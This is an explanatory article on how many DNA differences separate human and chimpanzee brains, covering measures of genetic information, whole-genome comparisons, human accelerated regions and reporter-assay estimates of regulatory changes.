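# How much genetic information separates human from chimpanzee brains

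## What does it mean to measure the genetic difference between two brains?

The genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains is the part of the difference between the two species' genomes that affects how a brain grows and works. This part is hard to isolate because neither genome has a section reserved for the brain, and many of the differences between the genomes probably have no effect on any part of the body. It is also hard to quantify because biologists measure genetic information in several ways. The same few DNA changes can amount to more than a hundred bits under one definition and a single bit under another.

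Human and chimpanzee brains differ mostly in how many cells they have. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has roughly twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, an increase of about eight billion. The cortical layers are the same, and nobody has yet confirmed a type of neuron that only humans have. Researchers still largely don't know which DNA changes produced the increase.

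### DNA and how it changes

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical letters: A, C, G and T. A human genome has about three billion of them. A gene is a stretch of DNA whose letters specify a protein, and proteins do most of the chemical work in a cell. Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, but a neuron differs from a liver cell because different genes are active in it. Which genes are active depends largely on regulatory elements, stretches of DNA that control when, where and how strongly a gene is active. A promoter is a regulatory element at the start of a gene. An enhancer does a similar job from further away, and one gene often has several, each for a different tissue.

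A mutation is a new change in DNA, often a copying error that swaps one letter for another. It starts in a single individual, and most mutations soon disappear because the few carriers happen not to pass them on. Occasionally one spreads to the whole population, which can happen by chance alone through a process called drift. If a population holds N copies of a gene, a new mutation with no effect on survival or reproduction has a 1-in-N chance of eventually replacing the other versions. Natural selection makes a mutation more likely to spread if it helps its carriers survive or reproduce, and less likely if it hinders them. Once a new letter has replaced the older one throughout a lineage, the change is called a substitution. The letter looks the same whether drift or selection spread it.

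Humans and chimpanzees both descend from a population of apes that lived six to seven million years ago, give or take a million years. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dated the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Such dates depend on the assumed length of a generation. *Generation Length* describes an estimate, based on the actual ages of chimpanzee and gorilla parents, that moved the split back to seven or eight million years ago.

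Mutations have accumulated in both lineages since they split, so about half of all the differences arose on the chimpanzee branch. Comparison with a third species helps show where each change arose. If chimpanzees and gorillas share a letter and humans have another, the change most likely happened on the human branch, the line of descent from the common ancestor to living humans. *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution* applies this test to regulatory DNA in the developing hand and foot, and finds about 2.5 million substitutions on the human branch and 2.0 million on the chimpanzee branch. These counts exclude positions where the letter still varies within a species, so they approximate the number of fixed differences, positions where all humans carry one version and all chimpanzees another.

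Some of these differences are probably older than the split. Yoo and colleagues' data suggest that the ancestral population was large, and so would have carried a lot of variation. Each branch could inherit both versions of a DNA letter and later lose a different one.

### King and Wilson's argument

In 1975 the biologists Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson published a comparison of a large set of human and chimpanzee proteins. The proteins were nearly the same, yet King and Wilson wrote, as quoted in The Scientist, that humans and chimpanzees "differ far more than sibling species in anatomy and way of life". (Sibling species are so similar that even specialists struggle to tell them apart.) King and Wilson concluded that the few protein differences could not account for this contrast, and that changes in the control of gene activity must explain much of it. Wilson's group had already found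 the same mismatch between proteins and anatomy in birds, frogs and other mammals.

Carroll (2005), in *Evolution at Two Levels*, gives a good reason to expect regulation to matter. Many of the proteins that shape a growing body act in several tissues, so a change in such a protein affects all of those tissues and is likely to damage at least one. A change in an enhancer affects only the tissue that the enhancer serves. Carroll's example is the stickleback, a small fish. Some populations have a much reduced pelvic fin because of a change at a gene called *Pitx1*, yet their Pitx1 protein is identical to that of fish with full fins. They lack *Pitx1* activity in the tissue that would form the fin, but the gene still works elsewhere in the body. The mutation must therefore lie in a regulatory element.

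Carroll points out, though, that King and Wilson's argument about humans rested entirely on negative data. Proteins seemed insufficient to explain the differences, so they concluded that the cause had to be elsewhere, but they had no regulatory change to show. A small number of protein changes can also have a large effect, and later figures leave room for proteins to matter. *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced* reports that 29% of the proteins that match one to one between the species are identical, so about seven in ten differ, if only slightly. A later genome-wide analysis, described in Technology Networks' *Genetic Switches Play Big Role in Human Evolution*, suggests that regulatory binding sites may have undergone about as many adaptive changes as the genes themselves. Carroll considers regulation the leading hypothesis for anatomy, including the wiring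 of the brain, but gives protein changes a key role in physiology, for example in digestion and defence against disease. Regulatory changes still seem to explain much of the difference between the species, but it would go too far to say they explain all of it.

If regulation matters this much, the genetic difference is harder to measure. Biologists can often infer the effect of a protein change from the DNA, because they know which letters specify which amino acids, the units of a protein. No comparable code exists for regulatory elements, and Carroll notes that biologists cannot tell meaningful changes from meaningless ones by inspection alone. Changes also interact, so a list of differences does not divide neatly into those that matter and those that don't. *Molecular evolution in light of regulatory-coding epistasis* (Venkataraman and Landry, 2026) reviews cases where the effect of a protein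 change depends on how active the gene is, so that a mutation can be nearly useless alone but valuable in combination with another.

### What a bit is

A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. The word first appeared in print in mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication (Lloyd, *From the Analog to the Digital*). The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. A random DNA letter carries two, because two yes-or-no questions always identify it. The first is "Is it A or C?" The second is "Is it A?" if the answer was yes, or "Is it G?" if it was no.

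The number of bits in a sequence depends on how predictable its letters are as well as how many there are. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, gives an example from a small RNA gene of the bacterium *E. coli*. At one position, 17 of 33 known sequences have a C, 6 a T, 5 an A and 5 a G. Someone who always guesses C will be right about half the time, compared with a quarter if the four letters were equally common, and the uncertainty is 1.765 bits instead of 2. A second position pairs chemically with the first, so anyone who knows the first letter can predict the second with certainty, and the second adds no bits.

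### Three meanings of genetic information

Different definitions can give very different measurements of the same DNA. In an invented example, the human and chimpanzee versions of a 1,024-letter stretch differ at ten positions, all of them changed on the human branch. Eight of the changes spread by genetic drift and have no effect. The other two are in an enhancer active in the growing brain. Together they make one class of cells keep dividing for longer, and selection favoured them.

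**Description length** is the number of bits needed to list the differences so that one version can be rebuilt from the other. Each entry needs a position, which takes 10 bits because there are 1,024 (2^10) possible positions, and a new letter, which takes 2 bits in the simplest code. Ten entries at 12 bits each make 120 bits. A more efficient code would use fewer bits, but it would still have to include the eight changes that have no effect, because description length measures what is needed to rebuild the sequence exactly, regardless of what each change does.

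**Selected information** measures, in bits, how far selection has moved a population from what chance alone would produce. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines it as the sum of ψ(u) × log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)] over all possible outcomes, where φ(u) is the probability of outcome u without selection and ψ(u) is its probability with selection. If evolution were rerun many times under the same conditions, positions under strong selection would end up with the same letters each time, while the rest would vary. At a position where chance would make all four letters equally likely and selection makes one of them certain, the formula gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The two useful changes therefore contribute 4 bits, provided that the letters at those positions made no difference before, and the eight idle ones contribute none.

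The number of bits depends on the comparison used. Chance makes all four letters equally likely only in the very long run. Over six or seven million years, it would leave most positions unchanged. A favoured change is therefore less likely to occur by chance when measured from the common ancestor, and the same formula would give it more than 2 bits.

**Information expressed in the phenotype** is measured from animals' traits rather than their DNA. (The phenotype is everything observable about an organism, from its cells to its behaviour.) Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, measures how narrowly a population's traits cluster. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while everyone in another species has blue, the second species has one more bit for eye colour. Likewise, a population whose body weights spread 5 kg either side of 50 kg has one more bit than a population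 whose weights spread 10 kg either side, since halving the range is equivalent to answering one yes-or-no question. In the invented case, if half of the early human population had the longer period of cell division and everybody has it today, the gain is 1 bit.

The same ten changes come to 120 bits, 4 bits or 1 bit, and none of these figures is a mistake. Worden argues that bits in the genome have no simple relation to bits in the phenotype, and the eight changes that have no effect show why. Hledík and colleagues do show that selection cannot specify traits more precisely than it specifies the DNA behind them. They use their own measure of phenotypic information, which takes the outcome without selection as its baseline. In the invented example, that measure could not exceed 4 bits.

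People do confuse these quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* defines a bit as the ability to eliminate half the possibilities, and warns readers not to think of bytes on a hard drive. From a limit on how many such bits selection can supply, it concludes that the meaningful DNA specifying a human must fit into 25 megabytes. In the comments under *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?*, a reader objected that the argument had switched from one sense of information to another.

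A cap on selected information limits the number of letters that selection can hold exactly in place, at 2 bits each. It doesn't limit how much DNA can have a slight influence in the same way, because many positions can share one bit. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population with 1,000 positions under weak selection, each with a better and a worse version. Selection tilted each position only a little towards the better version, for about 0.088 bits per position and 88 bits in total. All 1,000 positions mattered, but together they carried only as much information as 44 letters held exactly in place.

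An estimate for the brain therefore has to start with all the differences between the two genomes, because that list determines the description length and sets an upper limit on every later count. Experiments can then narrow the list to the differences that act in the brain. Whether selection favoured those differences is a separate question, because a change that alters the brain can also spread by drift. The conversion into bits comes last, because it depends on which changes are on the list and which of the three definitions applies.

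## How different are the two genomes as a whole?

*Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) reported the first full count of the differences, using DNA from a captive male chimpanzee called Clint. His genome and the human one had different letters at 1.23% of the positions that could be compared, or about 35 million single-letter differences in total. There were also about five million places where one genome had letters that the other lacked. Geneticists call these indels, short for insertions and deletions, because two genomes alone can't show whether one species gained the letters or the other lost them.

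Among the indels the Consortium could read in full, 45% involved a single letter and 96% involved fewer than 20. But about 70,000 indels longer than 80 letters contained 73% of the affected sequence. Each species had 40 to 45 million letters that the other lacked, or about 90 million between them. The five million indels therefore affected more than twice as many letters as the 35 million single-letter changes. Some of the larger indels are transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. One family, Alu, has added about 7,000 copies to the human genome since the two species split and about 2,300 to the chimpanzee's.

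The single-letter differences are most common where mutation is frequent. A C followed by a G is chemically unstable, and letters in such pairs mutate 10 to 12 times as often as others. These letters make up 2.1% of those compared but account for a quarter of the differences. The Consortium concluded that most of the 35 million differences reflect genetic drift, and that a minority with real effects is hidden among them.

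Whole genes can also be extra or missing. Minkel's *Human-Chimp Gene Gap Widens from Tally of Duplicate Genes* describes how the geneticist Matthew Hahn and colleagues counted the copies of each gene in humans, chimpanzees and three other mammals. They estimated that the human branch gained 689 copies and lost 86, while chimpanzees lost 729 that humans still have. The 1,418 copies that one species has and the other lacks are about 6% of the roughly 22,000 genes in each genome.

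### What the complete genomes added

The 2005 draft was weakest in repetitive DNA. The Consortium read short fragments and pieced them together by computer, which works badly when many fragments look alike. Twenty years later, Yoo and colleagues filled in most of the missing parts using methods that read much longer pieces. They sequenced six ape species and completed 215 chromosomes from end to end. Where the human and chimpanzee genomes line up, between 1.3% and 1.4% of the letters on the ordinary (non-sex) chromosomes differ, which is almost the same as the earlier figure.

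Surprisingly, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align with the genome it was compared with or had no simple one-to-one match there. Yoo and colleagues call the unaligned share "gap divergence", and it covered 5 to 15 times as many letters as the single-letter differences did. The 27.3% figure comes from the comparison with gorillas, not from comparing humans with chimpanzees.

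Much of this sequence lies in parts of the genome that change unusually fast. Centromeres, the regions cells use to pull chromosomes apart during division, consist largely of one short sequence repeated thousands of times. *Structural variation in humans and our primate kin* (Rocha, Lou and Sudmant, 2024) reports that the larger repeating patterns there are almost completely different in each primate species studied. It also reports that 93–98% of the human X chromosome aligns with those of other apes, but only 14–27% of the Y does. Other gaps fall in the caps near the ends of chromosomes and in long duplicated stretches. Some of those duplications contain genes active in the growing brain, so at least some of the unaligned sequence may have a function.

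Still, a large gap divergence doesn't mean that the species differ by that much in ways that affect the body. Rocha and colleagues note that human Y chromosomes range from 45 to 85 million letters. Two men's Y chromosomes can therefore differ in length by up to 40 million letters, which is more than the 35 million single-letter differences between a human and a chimpanzee. Even within a single gorilla studied by Yoo and colleagues, about 14% of one copy of the genome had no aligned counterpart in the other copy. Part of that may be a technical failure, since software has trouble matching repeats in one sequence to the corresponding repeats in another.

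A single mutation can also affect the two measures very differently. Suppose a 100,000-letter stretch occurs once in chimpanzees and twice in humans, with all copies identical. The single-letter difference is zero and the gap is 100,000 letters, yet one duplication could have produced that gap. The 2025 figure therefore doesn't refute the 2005 one. The Consortium itself reported that indels affected more sequence than substitutions, and the complete genomes extended that result to previously unreadable DNA.

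### Why the percentages disagree

Where human and chimpanzee DNA lines up, 1.23% of single letters differ, so the match is usually rounded up to 99%. Mongabay's *Chimps and Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005) reported the Consortium's figure of a 96% match, which comes from the same data but also subtracts the 3% of sequence in insertions and deletions (indels). Figures below 96% include other kinds of difference.

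| Share in common | What counts as a difference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 99% | Different letters at positions that line up | The Consortium |
| About 96% | The same, plus letters that only one species has | Mongabay |
| About 94% | Gene copies that only one species has | Minkel |
| 72.7–87.5%, depending on the apes compared | Any sequence without a simple one-to-one match | Yoo and colleagues |

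None of these percentages measures how different the brains are. The number of separate changes is a better starting point for that than the number of letters affected, because evolution could keep or lose each change. Single-letter substitutions are by far the most common changes and the easiest to count.

### Which branch changed

Comparison with gorillas assigns most differences to the right branch, because the same change rarely arises independently in two species. It can go wrong where a difference dates back to variation in the ancestral population. Suppose the ancestors of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had an A, then a G arose and both versions persisted for millions of years. If gorillas and chimpanzees happened to keep the G and humans the A, humans would appear to have changed when they had kept the original letter. The conditions for this error are common. Yoo and colleagues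 estimate that in 39.5% of the DNA on the ordinary chromosomes, the family tree of the sequence differs from that of the species, so that humans or chimpanzees are closer to gorillas there than to each other. The error affects far fewer than 39.5% of letters, because only mutations from a limited period of shared ancestry cause it. Adding orangutans catches many of these cases, because an orangutan with an A would show that the A came first.

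The human and chimpanzee branches have accumulated almost equal numbers of substitutions since the two lineages split. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, aligned 20 complete genome sequences from humans and other apes. They estimated about 0.0061 substitutions per letter on the human branch and 0.0060 on the chimpanzee branch.

### Differences between individuals

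A comparison of one human with one chimpanzee also includes differences between individuals. Clint's two copies of the genome differed from each other at roughly one letter in a thousand. If the human carries an uncommon letter where most people have the chimpanzee's, it will look like a difference between the species. The Consortium estimated that such variation accounts for 14–22% of the single-letter differences, so fixed differences make up at most 1.06% of positions.

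Comparing more individuals removes many of these false differences. When Luo and colleagues replaced a single human genome with eight, their list of the fastest-changing regions on the human branch shrank from 3,268 to 1,596. The drop is even steeper for proteins. *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced* starts with 122,490 places where the standard human and chimpanzee sequences have different amino acids. Removing those where at least one person in a large database has the chimpanzee version leaves 100,639. Removing those where another primate has the human version, mostly because the change happened on the chimpanzee branch, leaves 33,807. Further checks for alignment errors and a larger human database reduce the number to 6,210. That may be too low, because the checks discard the first and last tenth of every protein, including any genuine changes there, or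 too high, because the analysis used only one standard genome for each of the other primates.

The count also depends heavily on how strictly "fixed" is defined. *The gene-regulatory evolution of the human skeleton* (Yan, Mishol and colleagues, 2026) counted a substitution only if all 139 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans with usable data carried the old letter, and none of 15,708 living people, three Neanderthals and one Denisovan (a member of another extinct human group) carried anything but the new one. It also excluded highly repetitive DNA and positions close to an indel. This left 5,731,772 substitutions.

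That number is a minimum. Yan and colleagues could examine 84% of the sequence within the regulatory DNA they studied, so missing sequence explains only a small part of the reduction there. Most of it must come from requiring every human copy to have the new letter. This requirement gets harder to meet as samples grow, because a single person with a mutation at that position disqualifies a change that everybody else shares. In a larger collection of human genomes, only 80.5% of the substitutions still had no exceptions, but 99.96% of them had the new letter in more than 999 of every 1,000 copies. A standard that allows rare exceptions is surely more useful for studying what makes human brains human.

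### How old the changes are

Comparisons with Neanderthals and Denisovans give rough dates for the changes. Their lineage separated from that of living humans around 600,000 years ago, about a tenth of the way back to the split from chimpanzees. A DNA letter that all living people share but these extinct relatives lacked probably arose or spread after that separation.

There are few such letters. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx (2019), in *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins*, compared thousands of living people with two Neanderthals and one Denisovan. They found 12,027 fixed single-letter changes, of which only 42 alter an amino acid, in 36 genes. An earlier study, which compared fewer living people, had found 31,389. Sample size again explains part of the drop, since 29,358 positions in the newer catalogue have the modern letter in more than 99.5%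 of copies. The list of 42 omits 12 protein changes from earlier work because the files that Kuhlwilm and Boeckx used had no usable reading at those positions.

Yan and colleagues cite 14,042 substitutions that distinguish living humans from Neanderthals and Denisovans, and 5.7 million that all of these humans share. The older, shared changes outnumber the recent ones by about 400 to one. This is the fairest comparison because both counts use similarly strict rules.

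Based on time alone, the ratio would be nearer ten to one. The recent list is so short largely because many of the letters that arose in the last 600,000 years still vary between people, so they don't count as fixed. A looser threshold includes some of them. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx found 136,435 changes that at least 90% of copies now carry, including 647 that alter a protein. Even these are under 1% of any reasonable total for the human branch.

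So nearly all the fixed changes on the human branch were in place before the lineages of living humans and Neanderthals split. This fits the evidence on brain size, since Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of living people, although their skulls, and probably their brains, developed a different shape. Some of the later changes may well have affected cognition, and Kuhlwilm and Boeckx point to several in genes involved in cell division and in neurons. But they expect these recent differences to be subtle compared with those that built up after the split from chimpanzees.

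### A working figure for the human branch

The best current estimate, based on complete genomes, is 17 to 18 million substitutions on the human branch. It comes from applying Luo and colleagues' rate of 0.0061 per letter to a genome of 2.8 to 3 billion letters. They measured the rate only at positions in genes where changing a letter leaves the protein the same. Extending it to the whole genome is reasonable, because the Consortium found that such positions differ between the species at about the same overall rate as the non-coding DNA inside genes. A more serious weakness is that the eight human sequences come from people of European, Ashkenazi and Han Chinese ancestry. Without African genomes, some changes will look fixed when they aren't.

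Other methods give slightly lower numbers. Half of the Consortium's 35 million differences is 17.5 million, and subtracting the 14–22% due to variation within species leaves about 14 to 15 million. *CADD* describes a program that predicts which mutations are harmful. It was trained partly on letters that are fixed or nearly fixed in humans but absent from the reconstructed genome of the human–ape ancestor. According to *pCADD*, which adapts the method to pigs, the human version was trained on about 31 million changes, half real and half simulated, which implies about 15.5 million real ones. Both counts are probably somewhat too low because they are based on older alignments with more missing sequence.

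About 17 million single-letter substitutions is therefore a sensible working figure for the human branch, with a plausible range of 14 to 18 million. The figure includes changes that are nearly but not completely fixed, and would fall to around 6 million under Yan and colleagues' strictest test. It leaves out indels, perhaps 2.5 million if half arose on the human branch, and any changes in DNA that still can't be aligned.

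## How many changes alter gene activity in the developing brain?

Most of the 17 million or so substitutions on the human branch probably have no effect on gene activity. Geneticists look for the exceptions mainly by searching for places in the genome where changes cluster, or by building the human and ape versions of a sequence and comparing what each does in living cells. Nobody has yet counted all the changes that alter gene activity in the developing brain, but experiments so far allow a rough estimate.

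### Regions that changed quickly

A human accelerated region (HAR) is a stretch of DNA that barely changed across vertebrates or mammals but changed quickly on the human branch. Selection must have kept removing mutations from the sequence while it was stable, which suggests that it did something useful. The rapid change that followed may mean that its function shifted in humans. Geneticists described the first HARs in 2006. About 3,000 are now known, and they average about 260 letters long, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*.

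A region needs few changes to count as a HAR. *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease* gives an average of about 1.7 human changes per 100 letters, compared with 0.2 for chimpanzees. All HARs together would therefore contain around 13,000 human substitutions, less than 0.1% of the total. About 96% of HARs lie outside protein-coding DNA, and many look like regulatory elements. In *Machine learning dissection of Human Accelerated Regions in primate neurodevelopment*, Whalen, Inoue and colleagues (2023) checked 2,645 non-coding HARs against maps of human tissues and found signs of regulatory activity in the brain for 1,846, and in other tissues for only 935.

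A search for HARs misses enhancers that arose from DNA with no previous function, because such DNA was never conserved. Human ancestor quickly evolved regions (HAQERs) include these enhancers, since a region only needs a large number of changes to qualify. Luo and colleagues looked for 500-letter windows with at least 29 changes on the human branch, where the average rate would give about three. The 1,596 regions on their September 2026 list cover 0.05% of the genome and contain at least 46,000 changes.

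A cluster of changes doesn't prove that selection favoured them, because a high mutation rate can produce the same pattern. If each of N copies of a stretch of DNA gains u new mutations per generation, the population gains N × u. If these mutations have no effect, drift spreads one in N of them through the whole population, so substitutions build up at u per generation, whatever the population's size. A stretch that mutates ten times as often as average will therefore gain ten times as many substitutions, even without selection.

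HAQERs mutate unusually often. Luo and colleagues found many of them in repetitive DNA, which is prone to mutation, and estimates based on new mutations in living people also showed a high rate. HARs mutate at about the normal rate for the genome. In both groups, gene conversion can leave a pattern that looks like selection. It happens when a cell repairs one chromosome by copying the matching stretch from its partner. This process tends to favour G and C over A and T, so a G or C can spread without helping its carriers. Luo and colleagues note that 87 HAQERs overlap places where this probably happened, and Whalen and colleagues estimate that about 20% of HARs show a pattern consistent with it. Luo and colleagues still see signs of past selection in HAQERs as a group, but they expect that mutation and chance alone produced some of them.

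Few HAQERs seem to be in use in the developing cortex. Cells keep much of their DNA tightly packed, and regulatory elements usually work only where the packing is loose enough for proteins to reach them. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development* (Abeykoon, Dzikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 50 of the 1,581 HAQERs on an older list overlapped loosely packed DNA in cultured cells from human fetal cortex. The team then silenced those 50 and linked 26 of them to a drop in the activity of a nearby gene. The count depends on conditions, though. In earlier data that the paper cites, 23 HAQERs overlapped loosely packed DNA in cortical progenitors, rising to 37 after researchers activated a growth signal called Wnt.

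Luo and colleagues also tested seven HAQERs from the new list in the brains of mouse embryos, and all seven worked as enhancers. They had chosen HAQERs that overlapped loosely packed DNA in the developing brain, which made positive results more likely. The experiment confirms that some HAQERs can act in the brain, but because it compared each one with scrambled DNA instead of the ape version, it doesn't show whether the human changes made a difference.

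### How a reporter assay works

A reporter assay can measure that difference directly. Yan and colleagues used one in their September 2026 study of the human skeleton. They tested cartilage cells, not brain cells, but they covered far more of the human branch than any of the neural experiments described below. The assay had five steps:

1. **Choosing the changes.** Yan and colleagues started with their list of 5.7 million strictly fixed substitutions and kept those in or very near likely promoters and enhancers. Chemical marks on DNA packaging, mapped across 839 human tissues and cell types, showed where these elements probably were. This left 561,410 substitutions.
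2. **Building the pairs.** They synthesised a 270-letter sequence around each substitution twice, once with the human letter and once with the ape letter. Substitutions close together went into the same sequence, which reduced the total to 366,402 pairs.
3. **Adding barcodes.** They attached short identifying sequences, called barcodes, to each test sequence. A typical sequence had 73 different barcodes, which gave many separate measurements.
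4. **Putting the DNA into cells.** A modified virus inserted the sequences into the genomes of cartilage cells from human fetuses.
5. **Counting the copies.** If a test sequence works as a regulatory element, the cell copies its barcode into RNA. Yan and colleagues divided the RNA count by the DNA count to measure how strongly each sequence drove activity.

At least one version was active in 65,576 pairs, or 17.9% of the total. The human and ape versions differed significantly in 15,077 pairs, which is 23% of the active pairs but only 4.1% of all those tested, even though the tested DNA already looked regulatory. About 750 of the 15,077 are probably false positives, because the statistical threshold allowed for 5%.

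A weakness of the method is that it tests each sequence in an unfamiliar location, without the DNA that normally surrounds it. The sequence may be active there even if cartilage cells normally keep it tightly packed, or inactive because it depends on another sequence far away in the genome. Whalen and colleagues call such assays permissive because they can detect activity that a sequence doesn't have in its normal place. Comparisons within each pair are more reliable, since both versions go through the same process.

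### Tests in neural cells

Whalen and colleagues tested the human and chimpanzee versions of 714 HARs in neural progenitors, the dividing cells that give rise to neurons. They grew the progenitors from both human and chimpanzee stem cells. Of the 714 HARs, 293 were active, and 159 of those differed in activity between the two versions. The human version was more active in 70 and the chimpanzee version in 89. The results were nearly the same in human and chimpanzee cells, so the differences had to come from the HAR sequences themselves.

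*Rewiring of human neurodevelopmental gene regulatory programs by human accelerated regions* covers more than 3,100 HARs and reports the opposite tendency, with the human changes mostly increasing enhancer activity. In *Enhancer Function and Evolutionary Roles of Human Accelerated Regions*, Whalen and Pollard (2022) collected the hit rates from this experiment and several others. In one of these, Uebbing and colleagues used neural stem cells to test 32,776 human-specific substitutions in HARs and in enhancers that are more active in humans than in other species.

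Weiss, Harshman and colleagues (2021), in *The cis-regulatory effects of modern human-specific variants*, tested a less selective sample, the 14,042 substitutions that separate living humans from Neanderthals and Denisovans, wherever they fell in the genome. They put the modern and archaic versions of each into 200-letter sequences and compared the activity of each pair in embryonic stem cells, neural progenitors and bone-forming cells. In neural progenitors, 602 pairs were active, and in 153 of those the two versions differed in activity.

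| Experiment | Cells | Tested | Active | Differed, as a share of all tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Cartilage | 366,402 pairs | 17.9% | 4.1% |
| Whalen and colleagues | Neural progenitors | 714 HARs | 41% | 22% |
| *Rewiring of human neurodevelopmental gene regulatory programs by human accelerated regions* | Human nerve-tumour line | 3,132 HARs | 49% | About 30% |
| Uebbing, in Whalen and Pollard | Neural stem cells | 1,363 HARs | 12% | About 3% |
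| Uebbing, in Whalen and Pollard | Neural stem cells | 3,027 enhancers | 34% | About 12% |
| Weiss and colleagues | Neural progenitors | 14,042 pairs | 4% | 1.1% |

Whalen and Pollard's review lists 61%, 28% and 35% as the shares of sequences that differed. The three approximate figures in the table assume these are shares of the active sequences, because if they were shares of all the sequences tested, more sequences would differ than were active.

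The results for HARs vary widely, from about 3% to 30%. The teams used different cells, ways of delivering the DNA and thresholds. Whalen and Pollard looked at 441 HARs that all three experiments had tested. Only 18 were active in all three, and only four differed between the species every time. A difference found in one experiment is therefore weak evidence by itself. But tests in whole animals do support the general result. Researchers have compared the human and chimpanzee versions of 27 HARs that act as enhancers in mouse or fish embryos, and nine differed visibly.

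Changes within a HAR can also cancel each other out. Whalen and colleagues used a computer model to predict the effect of each change and found that 43% of HARs contain some changes that increase activity and others that reduce it, in at least one tissue. They then built every combination of human and chimpanzee letters for three HARs, and all three contained opposing changes. Some later changes may have compensated for the effects of earlier ones. Counting every change that has an effect will therefore overstate the overall shift in gene activity.

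Most of the individual effects are small. Across the three cell types that Weiss and colleagues tested, 407 sequences differed, but the typical difference was only 1.2-fold, and just five exceeded twofold. Only 89 of the 407 differed in more than one cell type, and 87 of those differed in the same direction each time. So results from cartilage may be a fair guide to the direction of an effect in neural cells if the sequence is active in both, but they can't show which sequences matter in the brain.

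### What hybrid cells show

Hybrid cells can show whether changes affect real genes in their normal places, which reporter assays can't. Researchers fuse a human stem cell with a chimpanzee stem cell, so that both genomes share one nucleus and are exposed to the same proteins. If the human copy of a gene is more active than the chimpanzee copy, the cause must be in the DNA near the gene. The method also captures the effects of insertions, deletions and duplications, but it can't identify which change is responsible.

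Song, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Human-chimpanzee tetraploid system defines mechanisms of species-specific neural gene regulation*, applied this approach to neural progenitors and to excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons. In the progenitors, they found local changes at genes including *TNIK*, *FOSL2* and *MAZ* that altered the activity of many other genes involved in making neurons. In the neurons, a local change at *POU3F2* affected both how the cells fired and the genes for synapses, the connections between neurons. Comparing ordinary human and chimpanzee cells would therefore overcount regulatory changes, because many of the genes that differ are only responding to a change elsewhere.

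Even the local differences affect many genes. *The relationship between regulatory changes in cis and trans* describes an experiment on hybrid embryoid bodies, clumps of stem cells that develop into many kinds of tissue. The human and chimpanzee copies of 13,842 genes, well over half of all genes, differed in activity in at least one cell type. But the total combines results from 67 cell types, and with 65,247 cells to compare, the test could detect very slight differences. Fewer than 13,842 separate changes could also produce this result, since one regulatory element can influence several genes.

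### A rough estimate for the brain

No neural experiment has covered all of the regulatory DNA that Yan and colleagues tested, but their totals can be combined with the neural hit rates. There are three ways to do this for a single type of neural cell:

- **From cartilage to neural cells.** In the experiment by Weiss and colleagues, 153 sequences differed in neural progenitors and 243 in bone-forming cells. If cartilage behaves like bone, scaling the 15,077 differences by the same ratio gives about 9,500.
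- **From the modern-human changes.** Applying the 1.1% rate from neural progenitors to Yan and colleagues' 366,402 pairs gives about 4,000. But Weiss and colleagues sampled the whole genome, and a sequence is about three times as likely to be active if it carries regulatory marks. Tripling the result to allow for this gives about 12,000.
- **From HARs and brain enhancers.** Uebbing's figures imply that about 400 elements differed. If one substitution was responsible in each, that is 1.2% of the 32,776 tested. The same share of 561,410 substitutions is about 7,000.

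So roughly 10,000 substitutions probably have a detectable effect in one type of neural cell. The three results agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but the first two use the same experiment, and the third relies on DNA that researchers chose because it looked important.

Several assumptions could move the figure a long way:

- **One cell type at a time.** The developing brain contains many kinds of cell. Weiss and colleagues found 2.7 times as many differences across three cell types as in neural progenitors alone. The increase within the brain may be smaller, because its cells are more alike than bone and stem cells are.
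- **A strict definition of "fixed".** The 5.7 million substitutions that Yan and colleagues started with are about a third of the working figure for the human branch. If the rest have effects just as often, the estimate should be three times as high.
- **Sequences outside their normal place.** Weiss and colleagues found regulatory marks on 4,821 of their sequences in at least one human cell type, but on only 2,163 in the three types they tested. Neural progenitors may therefore use fewer than half of the regulatory elements in the estimate.
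- **Missing types of change.** The calculation leaves out insertions, deletions and duplications. Easterlin and Ahituv (2025), in *Lineage-specific regulatory evolution*, describe 800 short human deletions in otherwise conserved DNA that altered activity in at least one of six cell types. Including these would add less than a tenth to a count of 10,000, but they are only a small part of what is missing.
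- **Small effects.** Assays can't reliably detect very slight changes in activity, and there may be a great many of them.

A reasonable range for the developing brain is roughly 3,000 to 100,000 substitutions with a measurable effect on regulatory activity. The lower end is half the lowest of the three results. The upper end is the highest result, increased to allow for additional cell types and a looser definition of "fixed", and it is 0.6% of the 17 million substitutions on the human branch.

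Probably far fewer changes affected how the brain grows or works. Easterlin and Ahituv cite evidence that enhancers of the same gene can compensate for one another, so a 1.2-fold difference in one enhancer's activity may have no noticeable effect. A few changes could matter far more than the rest, especially those near a gene that controls many others.

### The chimpanzee branch changed about as much

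The human branch has at most slightly more regulatory changes than the chimpanzee branch, and on one measure the chimpanzee branch changed more. If the number of changes explained human cognition, the human branch should have many more.

| What was counted | Human branch | Chimpanzee branch |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with at least 29 changes in 500 letters | 1,596 | 2,517 |
| Genes with a local change in activity, in skeletal hybrid cells | 4,463 | 4,152 |
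| Substitutions in limb regulatory DNA | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |

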